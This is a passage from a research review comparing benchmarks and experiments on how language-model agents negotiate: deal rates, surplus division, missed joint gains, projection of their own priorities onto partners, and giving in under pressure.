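The option prices may be another part of the explanation. If every option is equally likely to appear, the average package has a list price of about $13,700 and a cost of about $6,850. Selling everything at list price would then earn about $6,850 per deal, close to the $6,816 DeepSeek earned. The concession rule opened at 2.2 times the list price and never went below 1.1 times. Its profit of $20,328 per completed deal implies an average price of about twice the list. Real car buyers rarely pay twice the list price for leather seats, so a model with ordinary knowledge of the world had little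 reason to ask that much. The size of the profit gap therefore depends on how Lei built the buyers. The warning about deal rates still holds, because Kimi's perfect record would have looked like success on any test that counted only agreements.

The concession rule's success does not carry over to other benchmarks either. In AgoraBench, a steady schedule of offers lost most of its deals, and in TERMS-Bench, fixed rules beat only GPT-4o-mini. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compares language models with rule-based, search-based and trained negotiators in one tournament.

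### What the benchmarks hold fixed

The table compares these benchmarks with three multi-issue tests from earlier in the report.

| Benchmark | Parties | Issues | Any compatible issue? | Overlap varied on purpose? | Counterpart | What researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 2 | 3 | No | No, values are random | Person or model | Own points |
| CaSiNo | 2 | 3 | No | No, priorities are random | Person | Own points, satisfaction |
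| LLM-Deliberation, Abdelnabi and colleagues | 6 | 5 | For some pairs of parties | No, whole games differ | Mostly copies of the same model | Whether enough parties can accept the final deal |
| NegotiationArena | 2 | 1 or more | No | No | Another model | Payoff |
| Davidson and colleagues | 2 | 1 or more | In some games | Yes | Same or another model | Deal rate, points |
| New Recruit, Sehgal and colleagues | 2 | 7 | Yes, one | No | Copy of the same model | Deal rate, points |
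| Li and colleagues | 2 | 5 | Yes, one | No, the mix is fixed | Another agent | Joint value, Pareto frontier |
| Bilateral trade, Bergemann and colleagues | 2 | 1 | No | No, the price range varies | Each of five models | Surplus share, deal rate, bad deals |
| TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 1 | No | No, the price range varies | Script with hidden traits | Six measures |
| AgoraBench, Oh and colleagues | 2 | Price, sometimes choice of product | No | No, the market varies | One fixed seller model | MERIT, deal rate |
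| PrefBench, Lei | 2 | 1 | No | No, the buyer's limit varies | Simulated buyer | Seller's profit |

Only Davidson and colleagues deliberately compare games with and without compatible issues, using models that are now several generations old. The newer benchmarks have better controls, but in most of them the agents negotiate only over a single price. Sehgal and colleagues point out that much of the work on bargaining agents also focuses on a single price.

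A single-price test fixes the amount of conflict in advance, but researchers can still see how agents divide the surplus, whether they miss deals that would benefit both, and whether they accept deals they should refuse. Changing the width of the price range also tests the prediction that deadlock is most common when the surplus is small. Bergemann and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 80% of its purchases among buyers with fairly low limits, its lowest rate, and 90% among those with the highest limits. But when agents negotiate only a price, no agreement is better for both sides than another, so they can't find or miss such an improvement.

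Winning on price and finding joint gains may also be different abilities. An agent that reveals nothing about its preferences protects itself when price is the only issue, but it makes trades between issues harder to find. In PieArena's job-offer exercise, pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved more joint value than pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents, while in TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 took more of the surplus than the newer GPT-5.5. These results are only weak evidence that the two abilities differ, because the model versions and the tasks were both different.

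Varying overlap would not be technically difficult. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a test with repeated negotiations among several parties, gives each party a scoring table for five issues with four options each. In one example, a party has 44 of its 100 points on one issue, 26 on another and 10 on each of the other three. A researcher could give another party the same numbers on different issues and measure how the deals change. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, offer a possible measure of overlap, the average overlap between the scoring tables of each pair of parties. They use it to describe how varied the games in LLM-Deliberation are, but not to make new games with more or less overlap.

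### How much the results depend on the set-up

Small changes to a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In LLM-Deliberation, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work through several steps in private before each message. GPT-4 succeeded in 15% of games with all the steps, and in 81% without two of them, calculating its score for earlier proposals and drafting several candidate deals. Also dropping the instruction to infer what the other parties wanted lowered the rate to 60%. In PrefBench, a prompt with fuller explanations raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's deal rate slightly but cut its average profit from $6,749 to $4,143.

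Scoring errors can also distort results. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the code for LLM-Deliberation lowered the developer's minimum score by ten points in every game and used an earlier proposal if the developer's final one was unreadable. Both errors could inflate success rates. The models' relative performance also changed from game to game, so they doubt that the benchmark supports a general ranking. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) report that agents first appeared to fail far more often in free conversation than under a structured protocol. Much of the difference disappeared when they checked the transcripts, because their software had missed agreements. One model's corrected success rate was about 97% in free conversation, compared with 100% under the protocol.

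A more basic problem is that a negotiation benchmark may not require negotiation. In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) had the developer in LLM-Deliberation propose a final deal without hearing from anyone. GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in nine of ten runs this way, compared with eight of ten when six agents talked. The developer can use a party's name, such as the Environmental League, and the description of the issues to guess what that party wants. The other parties do not really vote, since the software accepts any deal that meets their minimum scores.

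The agents could gain a lot by improving a deal that is already acceptable. García and colleagues also argue that they have no collective reason to do so, because 62 of the 77 acceptable deals in the main game lie on the Pareto frontier. This overstates the case, because with six parties almost any change makes someone worse off, so a deal can be on the frontier and still have a low total. The parties' average score ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 points across the acceptable deals. In another game it ranges from 54.2 to 85.7, and only 34 of the 89 acceptable deals are on the frontier. A score that only records whether a deal passes doesn't measure these gains.

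Results for the same model can also differ sharply between benchmarks that appear to test the same skill. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus each took about 60% of the surplus in TERMS-Bench but earned less than a random seller in PrefBench. Zhang and colleagues ran TERMS-Bench at the highest available reasoning setting, while Lei turned reasoning off for the main PrefBench runs. This difference cannot fully explain the gap, because DeepSeek V4 Pro took 62% of the surplus in TERMS-Bench but earned only $5,232 per episode in PrefBench with reasoning on, over a short run of 100 episodes. The visible list price may have mattered more, since a model that treats it as the normal price is unlikely to start much higher. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, instead compares agents with a mathematical model of rational bargainers in the same conditions.

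## Do agents fail to agree more often when their preferences conflict more?

In the few experiments that vary conflict directly, more conflict makes negotiations longer and leaves more agents with poor deals, but causes only slightly more failures to agree. Changing the agents' instructions, or having them keep notes, has affected the agreement rate much more.

### Planning a trip together

In the most direct test, *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026), three agents plan a one-day group trip. Each has a written character, preferences and personal goals. On its turn, an agent can ask the others questions, propose an itinerary or declare itself satisfied with the current one. A majority vote decides whether a proposal replaces the current itinerary. The meeting ends when all three agents declare themselves satisfied in a row, which counts as consensus, or after 100 turns.

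Kikuta ran 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict. In the aligned meetings, the participants wanted similar things. In the mixed meetings, their preferences partly overlapped and the group could resolve the conflicts by adjusting the plan. In the conflicting meetings, at least one participant had to give something up. A language model then rated each participant's satisfaction with the final itinerary from 1 to 10, and Kikuta counted those rated 4 or lower as badly off.

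| | Aligned | Mixed | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 10.3 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Average proposals | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Consensus rate | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Average satisfaction | 8.93 | 8.39 | 7.13 |
| Participants left badly off | 0.7% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

The lower consensus rate comes from only three meetings, so it could be chance. The rise in badly-off participants is much clearer, from 1 in 150 to 17 in 150. Kikuta describes a meeting in which two agents kept rejecting proposals from the third, which was playing a traveller called Elena. One of the two eventually urged Elena to wrap up, and Elena agreed to an itinerary that later scored 3 out of 10. The prompt had told the agents not to declare themselves satisfied merely because the discussion was going in circles.

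Conflict also changed whose proposals succeeded. When Kikuta fixed the speaking order, the second and third speakers got more of their proposals accepted than the first speaker did, but only in the mixed and conflicting meetings. The later speakers had already heard the others' objections. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others what they wanted.

All participants in the main comparison were copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, and other models may behave differently. In a separate check on mixed meetings, Qwen3.5-9B reached consensus every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did so in 80% of meetings and took almost three times as many turns. That gap between models is larger than the gap between aligned and conflicting preferences. A model also produced the satisfaction scores, and there was no points table or human rating to check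 them against.

Kikuta's levels also don't separate the two parts of preference overlap. A conflicting group might want different outcomes, care most about the same part of the trip, or both. The agents had no outside option either, such as travelling alone. In theory, conflict should prevent few deals without one, so the high consensus rate is to be expected.

### Opposing personas

*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider variety of conflicts while training a model to resolve disputes. Two copies of Qwen3-14B discuss a dilemma, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator. Each copy has a persona that tells it to favour one kind of solution. The study used 25 pairs of opposing personas, for example one that always wants the cheapest option and one that wants to invest in premium resources. The copies have up to seven rounds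 to agree on a concrete plan. After each round, GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have agreed, and it is instructed not to count cases where one copy gives in unwillingly.

The hardest pair, in which one persona wanted a perfectly orderly plan and the other wanted some randomness or chaos, agreed 82.5% of the time and needed 3.19 rounds on average. The easiest pair agreed 98.4% of the time. The difference was only about 16 percentage points, but the hardest pair failed about 11 times as often. About 3% of all negotiations during training failed, so most pairs must have been closer to the easy end. The plans' quality varied even less, with average scores from 4.36 to 4.88 out of 5.

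This is weaker evidence about conflict than it appears, because the researchers did not measure beforehand how far apart the personas were. The pair that found it easiest to agree combined an agent that always questions the premises of a task with one that follows instructions to the letter. Those aims sound about as opposed as order and chaos. Anantaprayoon and colleagues suggest that incompatible demands on a plan's structure are the hardest to reconcile, but they proposed this explanation after seeing which pair did worst.

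The set-up also encouraged agreement. Both agents had instructions to take account of the other's aim, and training gave no reward for failed negotiations. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 92% to 97% with the same set of personas. Agents told only to get the most for themselves might fail to agree more often.

### Two agents adjusting one answer

Both experiments suggest that conflict can make an outcome worse without preventing it. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyses a simple case in which this always happens. Two agents take turns adjusting a shared list of numbers. Each agent moves the numbers a small step towards its own target values, and neither can reject the other's changes or leave.

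The agents are tiny versions of the neural networks behind language models, trained to solve a regression problem (fitting a formula to data) in small steps. If x is the current setting, w\* and u\* are the two targets and η is the step size, the two turns are

x → x − η S_W (x − w\*)

x → x − η S_U (x − u\*)

S_W and S_U come from the data in each agent's prompt and determine how hard it pulls in each direction. With small steps, the process settles between the two targets. In the simplest case, where each agent pulls on every dial separately with strengths s_W and s_U, agent U's remaining error on a dial is

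s_W / (s_W + s_U) × the distance between the targets

Agent W's error is the rest of the distance between the two targets. If both agents pull equally hard, each ends up halfway between the targets, no matter how long they continue.

Cosentino and colleagues compare targets separated by different angles, measured from the dials' starting point. At a small angle, a step towards one target is also a step towards the other. At 90 degrees, moving straight towards one target makes no progress in the direction of the other. At 180 degrees, the targets lie in opposite directions. If the targets are equally distant and the agents pull equally hard, the formula gives each agent an error of sin(θ/2) times the original distance to its target, where θ is the angle. The error is about 5% of that distance at 6 degrees, 71% at 90 degrees and nearly 100% at 174 degrees.

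Most of the damage therefore occurs before the objectives become opposite. In simulations at roughly these three angles, Cosentino and colleagues found that the agents behaved similarly with orthogonal and opposite objectives, and that neither agent reached its target at any of the angles. With fully opposite targets and equal pulls, the agents end up exactly where they started.

In the model, conflict can also do less harm when agents have different priorities. The strength of an agent's pull on a dial is also the weight its objective gives to errors there. Suppose the agents' targets are one unit apart on each of two dials. If both agents put 80% of their weight on the first dial, they settle at the midpoint of both, and each has a weighted squared error of 0.25. If one agent instead puts 80% on the second dial, each gets within 0.2 of its target on the dial it cares about more, and both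 errors fall to 0.16. Both agents gain as if they had traded concessions, although neither proposes a trade.

The outcome can also be one-sided. An agent that knows the other's data and target can choose its own data so that each of its turns cancels the other's push. It then reaches its target exactly, and the other agent never reaches its own. The researchers confirmed this with the tiny networks and GPT-5-mini. The model explains how conflict lowers the quality of a compromise, but its agents cannot refuse a deal, so it cannot predict how often real negotiations fail.

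### Bargaining over a small surplus

Theory predicts that deadlock is most common when the surplus is small. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu test this in a supply chain. A seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. They have at most ten rounds to negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. Both sides get nothing without a deal, so a contract that benefits both always exists.

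The researchers compare the agents with a Bayesian benchmark, which predicts how two rational bargainers would behave if they updated their beliefs correctly after every offer. Under this benchmark, the bargainers agree within two rounds, and in 1.25 rounds on average. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with copies of themselves 2,160 times. The flagship models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the baseline models were older ones such as GPT-4o-mini.

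| | Benchmark | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| Average rounds | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 |
| Share of the possible surplus | 100% | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% |
| Share after the cost of delay | 96.4% | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% |

The strongest models took the longest and reached the best contracts. They tended to make and reject offers in search of better terms, while weaker models settled sooner. The last row includes a penalty for every extra round, which both agents' prompts stated. Rounds between language models take only seconds, so a real company might lose much less from the delay than the penalty implies.

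The agents failed to agree slightly more often when the surplus was smaller. The best contract creates a surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low, and the agents failed to agree in 0.5% of high-demand negotiations and 1.8% of low-demand ones. This tests preference overlap only indirectly, because the two sides' basic aims were the same in both cases. Failures to agree accounted for less than a quarter of the value the agents lost, while nearly two-thirds came from deals that were profitable for both sides but had poor terms.

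Results from price bargaining also suggest that weaker models have more trouble when the zone of possible agreement is narrow. Bergemann and colleagues divided buyers into five groups by the most they could pay. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 17% of the surplus in the lowest group and 30% in the highest, and it also closed fewer deals when its limit was low. OpenAI's o3 took 44% to 50% of the surplus in every group.

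Bargaining power can also affect agreement. Oh and colleagues found that when the seller had a monopoly, average deal rates fell by about 3% in single-item markets and 9% in multi-item ones. A rational buyer with fewer alternatives should be more willing to agree, so the drop seems to come from how the agents used or responded to the seller's stronger position.

### Failing to agree when a good deal exists

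Failure rates were much higher in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, where Sarker and colleagues had five agents negotiate a series of projects, with up to 15 rounds of proposals for each. A deal needs four of the five votes. One agent wants the talks to fail and has to hide this from the others. Every game contains a deal that gives the other four at least their reservation values, and they can pass it without the saboteur's vote. A game that ends without a deal therefore means that the four honest agents failed to agree.

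With reasoning turned on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in 47.0% of games and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%. Two of the honest agents had instructions to hold out for more than their minimum. They rejected 72% of the acceptable offers they received in the Gemini games and 81% in the Grok games. One agent turned down a deal worth 77 points because it hoped for one worth 92. Because the saboteur could also vote no, a single holdout was enough to block a deal. But DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of the same games, so the preferences alone did not make agreement unlikely.

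The researchers then let the agents rate one another after each game and carry the ratings into the next. The agents usually identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't significantly raise the agreement rate. Between 47.0% and 64.5% of games still ended without agreement, depending on the model, the set of games and the rating method. In a second set of games, with only one hard bargainer, the researchers gave Grok agents the same ratings and advice on how to use them, and the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Gemini agents did not benefit from the advice in the same way. At least for Grok, then, agents could avoid many deadlocks without any change in their preferences.

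*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) found an even larger effect from note-taking. Five agents negotiate a regulation, such as restrictions on banks' trading, for 15 turns in total, about three per agent. They have conflicting goals and limits they must not cross. On each turn, an agent can support or oppose the current position, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. If the talks fail, a public authority decides. An automatic rule counts a negotiation as successful if at least two parties keep conceding near the end or if nearly everyone supports the outcome.

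Without structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations failed. Turning on the models' private reasoning made no difference, with one agreement in 180 negotiations without it and none in 135 with it. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort made a counter-proposal on every turn. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning made concessions in 93% of its negotiations over emergency power cuts, but those negotiations also failed.

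The same models agreed in 141 of 180 negotiations when each agent had to keep private notes on the concessions so far, the other parties and the open issues. Writing the notes seems to have mattered, since neither a ready-made summary nor free private thinking produced any agreements in smaller tests with one model. Removing the word "concessions" from the note headings did not eliminate the benefit, so the headings were probably not just prompting the agents to give in.

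Andric also ran the banking negotiation in two versions, one with a divided industry and one with an industry that presented a united front. With notes, the agents agreed in 43 of 60 negotiations in the divided version and 45 of 60 in the united one. This is only a rough test of overlap, because the change affected how the industry coordinated as well as how far its positions agreed. The agents also had no numerical payoffs, so it is unclear whether agreeing was better for them than leaving the decision to the authority. Agreement was possible under the rules, since simple scripted agents that conceded as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 negotiations.

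### Rightly refusing and wrongly agreeing

Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent may reasonably refuse a deal worth exactly its reservation value, because agreeing can involve effort, risk or damage to its reputation. Whether a refusal was correct depends on the offer the agent received, even if a better deal was possible.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows how agents can deadlock even when they are right to reject the plans they are offered. Three representatives, all played by Qwen3-Next-80B, try to get the best payoff for their own groups. One chooses a plan to put to a vote, and a single no vote leaves every group with its fallback payoff. Two of the four possible plans benefit everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would offer one of them about half the time. The agents reached a deal that benefited everyone in only 6 of 60 games.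 When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, they reached such a deal in 31 of 60 games.

The voters approved all 37 offers that helped every group, and the representative of the losing group vetoed each of the other 83. The failures therefore came from the proposer, which already had the payoff information for every group but often chose a plan that one group was bound to reject. In an earlier study that Ali reports, GPT-4.1 agents passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, and all 15 left some group worse off. When all three agents had to agree, they passed only two offers, but both benefited everyone.

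Scripted counterparts make it easier to check whether a refusal was correct. In *TERMS-Bench*, the counterpart can walk out only if it would be worse off with the agent's current offer than with no deal. So when a deal is possible, a walkout means the agent asked for too much.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of accepting deals they should refuse. In the games with a saboteur, GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning agreed 99.5% of the time, but in 68% of those deals an agent accepted less than its minimum, so only about 32% of its games ended in a valid deal. Grok agreed in 66.5% of games without reasoning and 41.5% with reasoning. Excluding invalid deals lowers the rate without reasoning to about 36% and leaves the rate with reasoning unchanged.

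In the supply-chain study, baseline models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, even though the prompts told them to reject such contracts. Mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and flagship models never did. Among the baseline models, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one that could reason before answering. In most of these mistakes, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

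A smaller surplus may also make this mistake more common. Buyers accepted losses in 6.3% of low-demand negotiations and 3.9% of high-demand ones, probably because a low-demand contract leaves less room for error. Bergemann and colleagues found no such consistent pattern when they compared cheap and expensive goods. For weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that calculates each side's profit before a contract takes effect.

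## Do agents find the deals that benefit both sides?

When neither side can see the other's points, language model agents usually agree on deals that could be improved for one side without hurting the other. Newer models often find the best deal when the partner tells them what it wants, but most of them give up that deal if the partner threatens to leave. None of these experiments compares negotiations with more and less preference overlap, so they provide only indirect evidence of how overlap affects deals.

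### Shared interests missed about as often as by chance

The most precise evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who had agents negotiate job offers and supplier contracts in 40 scenarios. Agents from two model families played each scenario four times, twice in each assignment of roles, once when told to describe their priorities truthfully and once when allowed to misrepresent them. They nearly always reached a deal. The table compares their deals with packages drawn at random from those both sides would accept.

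| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable packages |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best option on the compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The compatible issue has five options, so a random choice would pick the best one 20% of the time. Random acceptable packages include it slightly more often, because a package with that option is more likely to satisfy both sides. The agents chose it no more often than that, although neither would have had to give anything up.

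The agents lost 3.7 percentage points less joint value than random packages did in the same scenarios, which is only about 15% of the gap between a random package and the best one.

Dishonesty explains little of the shortfall. Agents told to be truthful lost 19.5% of the joint value, and agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Reading one's own priorities into the partner

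To find out what the agents could have learned from each other, Li and colleagues gave a model the saved transcripts and one negotiator's points table, and had it infer what the other side wanted. It identified the partner's most important issue 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised the compatible issue 36.9% of the time, and its estimates of the partner's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. It was almost as confident when it was wrong about the top priority as when it was right.

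Li and colleagues then tested whether the reader was using its own preferences to infer the partner's. They gave the transcript to a reader that had taken no part in the negotiation but had its own private points table. The weights in this table matched the partner's in one version and were inverted in the other. The partner's messages and offers were identical in both versions, so a reader relying only on them would have given the same answers.

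The reader identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the inverted one. The 15-point difference (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1) is a sign of projection, or assuming that the other side shares one's own priorities. Projection resembles the fixed-sum error in people.

This directly tests how overlap affects an agent's understanding of its partner, but not how it affects their deals. An agent that projects its own priorities onto its partner is right only when the two sides have the same priorities. It is therefore most likely to misread its partner on tradeable issues, where an accurate reading would help it most.

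Projection doesn't seem to explain why the agents missed the compatible issue. The reader's own weights made little difference, since it recognised that issue 34.1% of the time with the matching table and 35.3% with the inverted one.

Other changes had smaller effects. Rewriting the partner's messages in an assertive tone instead of an accommodating one raised accuracy on the top priority by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change it. Only one model read the messages, so other models may project more or less.

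Better understanding also went with only slightly better deals. When Li and colleagues split the negotiations by how accurately the reader described the partner, the more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% for the less accurate half. Agents in the more accurate half did find the best option on the compatible issue more often, in 26.7% of deals compared with 18.8%. Li and colleagues propose making an agent commit to a guess about its partner before it sees its own points, which would prevent projection but might not change what the agent offers.

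### A partner who threatens to leave

More recent models look much better in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models work in teams. In 30 of its 240 tasks, a model has to reach an agreement with a teammate, usually over how to divide something. The model is told to maximize their combined score rather than its own.

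Each task has three versions. In the first, the model works alone and can see what both sides need. In the second, it negotiates with a calm partner. In the third, the partner insists on its own split, tries to make the model feel guilty and threatens to walk away. The partner's lines come from a fixed script, and other models classify each reply to determine which line comes next.

The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, always found the best split when working alone and found it 84% of the time with a calm partner. Under pressure, they reached the best joint total in 22% of runs. They asked what the partner needed in 99% of these runs but accepted the partner's weaker offer in 81%. Their deals still averaged 95% of the best joint total.

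In one round of CaSiNo, the camping game described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 valued firewood most and the other group valued water most. Opus found out the other group's priorities and proposed to take all the firewood and leave them all the water and food. This would have given Opus 15 points and the other group 24, the best possible total. The other group's leader instead demanded one package of firewood, two of water and all the food, and threatened to leave. Opus agreed, which left both sides worse off, with 14 points for Opus and 23 for the other group by the values they had stated. The script would have accepted Opus's original proposal if Opus had repeated it.

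More reasoning made the models give in more often. All six models that Wu and colleagues ran at a higher reasoning setting did worse on these tasks, by 0.3 to 11.7 points. In another camping task, Gemini 4 Argon at its default setting first asked what the other group valued, and it got the best total, 42 points, in all three runs. At the high setting, it guessed the other group's values and immediately proposed the best split. The partner refused to explain itself, and Argon accepted the partner's opening demand, which gave a total of 37 points.

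Agents sometimes hold firm without understanding what the proposals are worth. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra reached the best total in all three runs of a task where GPT-6 Astra gave in each time. Nemotron miscalculated the value of both its own proposal and the partner's, but kept repeating its proposal until the partner agreed. Astra correctly explained that its own proposal was worth 42 points and the partner's 40, but accepted the partner's proposal one message later.

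### Why one test looks so much better

The agents lost a fifth of the joint value in one study and a twentieth in the other. Much of that difference comes from the scoring.

If a coin toss decided who got each package in CaSiNo, the two sides' total would average 36 points. The best total in these tasks is 39 or 42, so random division already earns 86% to 92% of it. A deal worth 95% of the best total achieves about a third of the possible improvement over random division when the maximum is 39, and about two-thirds when it is 42. Both shares are well above the 15% in Li and colleagues' experiment, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Some of Wu and colleagues' tasks are not camping games, so the comparison is approximate.

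The choice of model had less effect on the percentage of the best total that deals achieved. Wu and colleagues report a joint score for 18 models that counts failures to agree as zero. Dividing each score by that model's agreement rate shows that completed deals achieved 91% to 96% of the best total for every model, from gpt-oss-120b (a small open OpenAI model from 2025) to the newest flagships. Li and colleagues don't name their two model families, so newer models might still do better on their scenarios.

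The number of possible deals matters more for finding the exact best one. In the camping task, three goods with three packages each can be divided in only 64 ways, and between one and four of those divisions give the highest total. Li and colleagues' agents had 3,125 possible deals to choose from. Still, a random division would reach the best camping total at most 6% of the time, so the flagship models' 84% with a calm partner is far above chance.

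The tasks also removed two of the main obstacles in ordinary bargaining. The partner usually revealed its priorities when asked, and the model had no reason to hide its own because its goal was the combined score. The camping game has no compatible issue, so these results don't show whether newer models would identify one.

### Giving without getting anything back

Knowing the partner's priorities may not be enough when each agent bargains for itself. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* with a buyer and a seller negotiating ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, delivery date, warranty and trade-in value of the buyer's old car. They drew new preferences at random for each negotiation. On some terms, such as the car's interior, the two sides could want the same option or different ones.

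In some negotiations, one or both agents received a summary of the other's preferences, ranked as critical, important or flexible. The prompt also included instructions for exploiting this information, such as demanding something in return for anything the other side needed badly. Copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a model from 2025, negotiated 100 times in each condition. In the table, a score of 0 means the deal was worth the same to an agent as walking away, and 1 means the agent got its ideal contract. The scores cover only completed deals.

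| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Combined score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the buyer's gain, but the seller's loss is less certain. The pattern was similar with DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

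Information therefore improved the deals that agents completed, though not always the average result. With failures counted as zero, the combined score fell from 0.95 to 0.87 when only the seller had the information. That drop depends on a failure rate that varied a lot between batches. When the researchers reran the condition without information for another comparison, only 5% of negotiations failed.

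The agents understood what they were told. Cosentino and colleagues used a model to extract the agents' beliefs about the other side from their written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' beliefs correctly identified one of the seller's five most important preferences and its direction.

The researchers then compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They measured whether the change moved towards what the agent thought its partner wanted, and whether it also improved the terms the agent itself cared about most. A good trade should do both. When agents made concessions, the terms they cared about most usually stayed about the same or got worse for them. This pattern was strongest for the agent that had information its partner lacked.

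The agents used what they knew about their partner mainly to accommodate it. When the two sides wanted different options on the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its preference 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. On average, the final price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer conceded instead. Among 123 sedan sales, the first price mentioned was a much better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price.

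The standard prompt may have encouraged the agents to give things away for nothing. It emphasized that reaching a deal was important, recommended that they seriously consider reasonable offers and urged them to converge in later turns. But it also told them never to give things away for nothing, so it doesn't fully explain why they did.

Accommodation still improved the joint outcome. When both agents knew each other's preferences, the average distance between their deals and the Pareto frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053 on the same scale. A concession that hurts one side a little and helps the other a lot raises joint value even if the other side gives nothing in return. But it leaves the conceding agent worse off than a trade in which both sides concede.

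Making agents ask for something in return did not clearly make their deals more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to complete a short plan before every offer, naming a term to concede, a term to demand and a package that linked the two. With information on both sides, the distance from the frontier hardly changed (0.058 with the plan, 0.053 without it), and the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. The plan did not clearly improve efficiency with DeepSeek-R1 either.

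In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then planned to offer accessories in return for lowering the allowance to $5,000. Each trade was reasonable on its own, but the seller's plan reduced the allowance the buyer had asked for instead of building on the buyer's offer.

### Keeping a ledger and ranking the partner's priorities

If agents lose track of a negotiation over several turns, part of the work can be moved out of the conversation. *GENEGO*, a negotiating agent from 2026, adds three components to a language model:

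- A ledger records every offer the agent has made or agreed to, so that it doesn't forget or contradict them.
- A partner model estimates the order of the opponent's preferences from the conversation.
- A tit-for-tat rule ties the agent's concessions to the opponent's and keeps the agent above its reservation value.

The partner model breaks a hard question into easier ones. Instead of asking for the opponent's complete ranking, it asks which of two items the opponent seems to prefer, and it repeats this for different pairs. It then combines the answers using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise results into a ranking, as in sports. Each item i gets a strength s_i, and the probability that the opponent prefers item i to item j is

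s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If food has a strength of 4 and water a strength of 1, the opponent should prefer food in 80% of comparisons. The method fits the strengths to all the answers, so one mistaken comparison won't necessarily spoil the ranking.

GENEGO recovered the opponent's exact order of preferences on 82% of turns and its top priority on 97%. Its rankings were right 94% of the time when its confidence was high and 14% when it was low, whereas the reader's confidence in Li and colleagues' experiment was almost no guide to its accuracy. The two studies used different negotiations, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from the method.

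GENEGO averaged 22.0 points per negotiation, about 15% more than the 19.1 averaged by a strong agent that relied on its prompt alone. The gain comes from all three of GENEGO's components together. It doesn't establish that both sides benefited, because the agent could have raised its own score by making better trades or by taking more of the value.

Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea in PieArena. They added one module that tracks the negotiation and helps the model infer what the other side wants, and another that sets goals for each round. Weaker models improved a lot and leading models only modestly, which suggests that the leading models already do some of this without the modules.

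### Estimating preferences from offers and conversation

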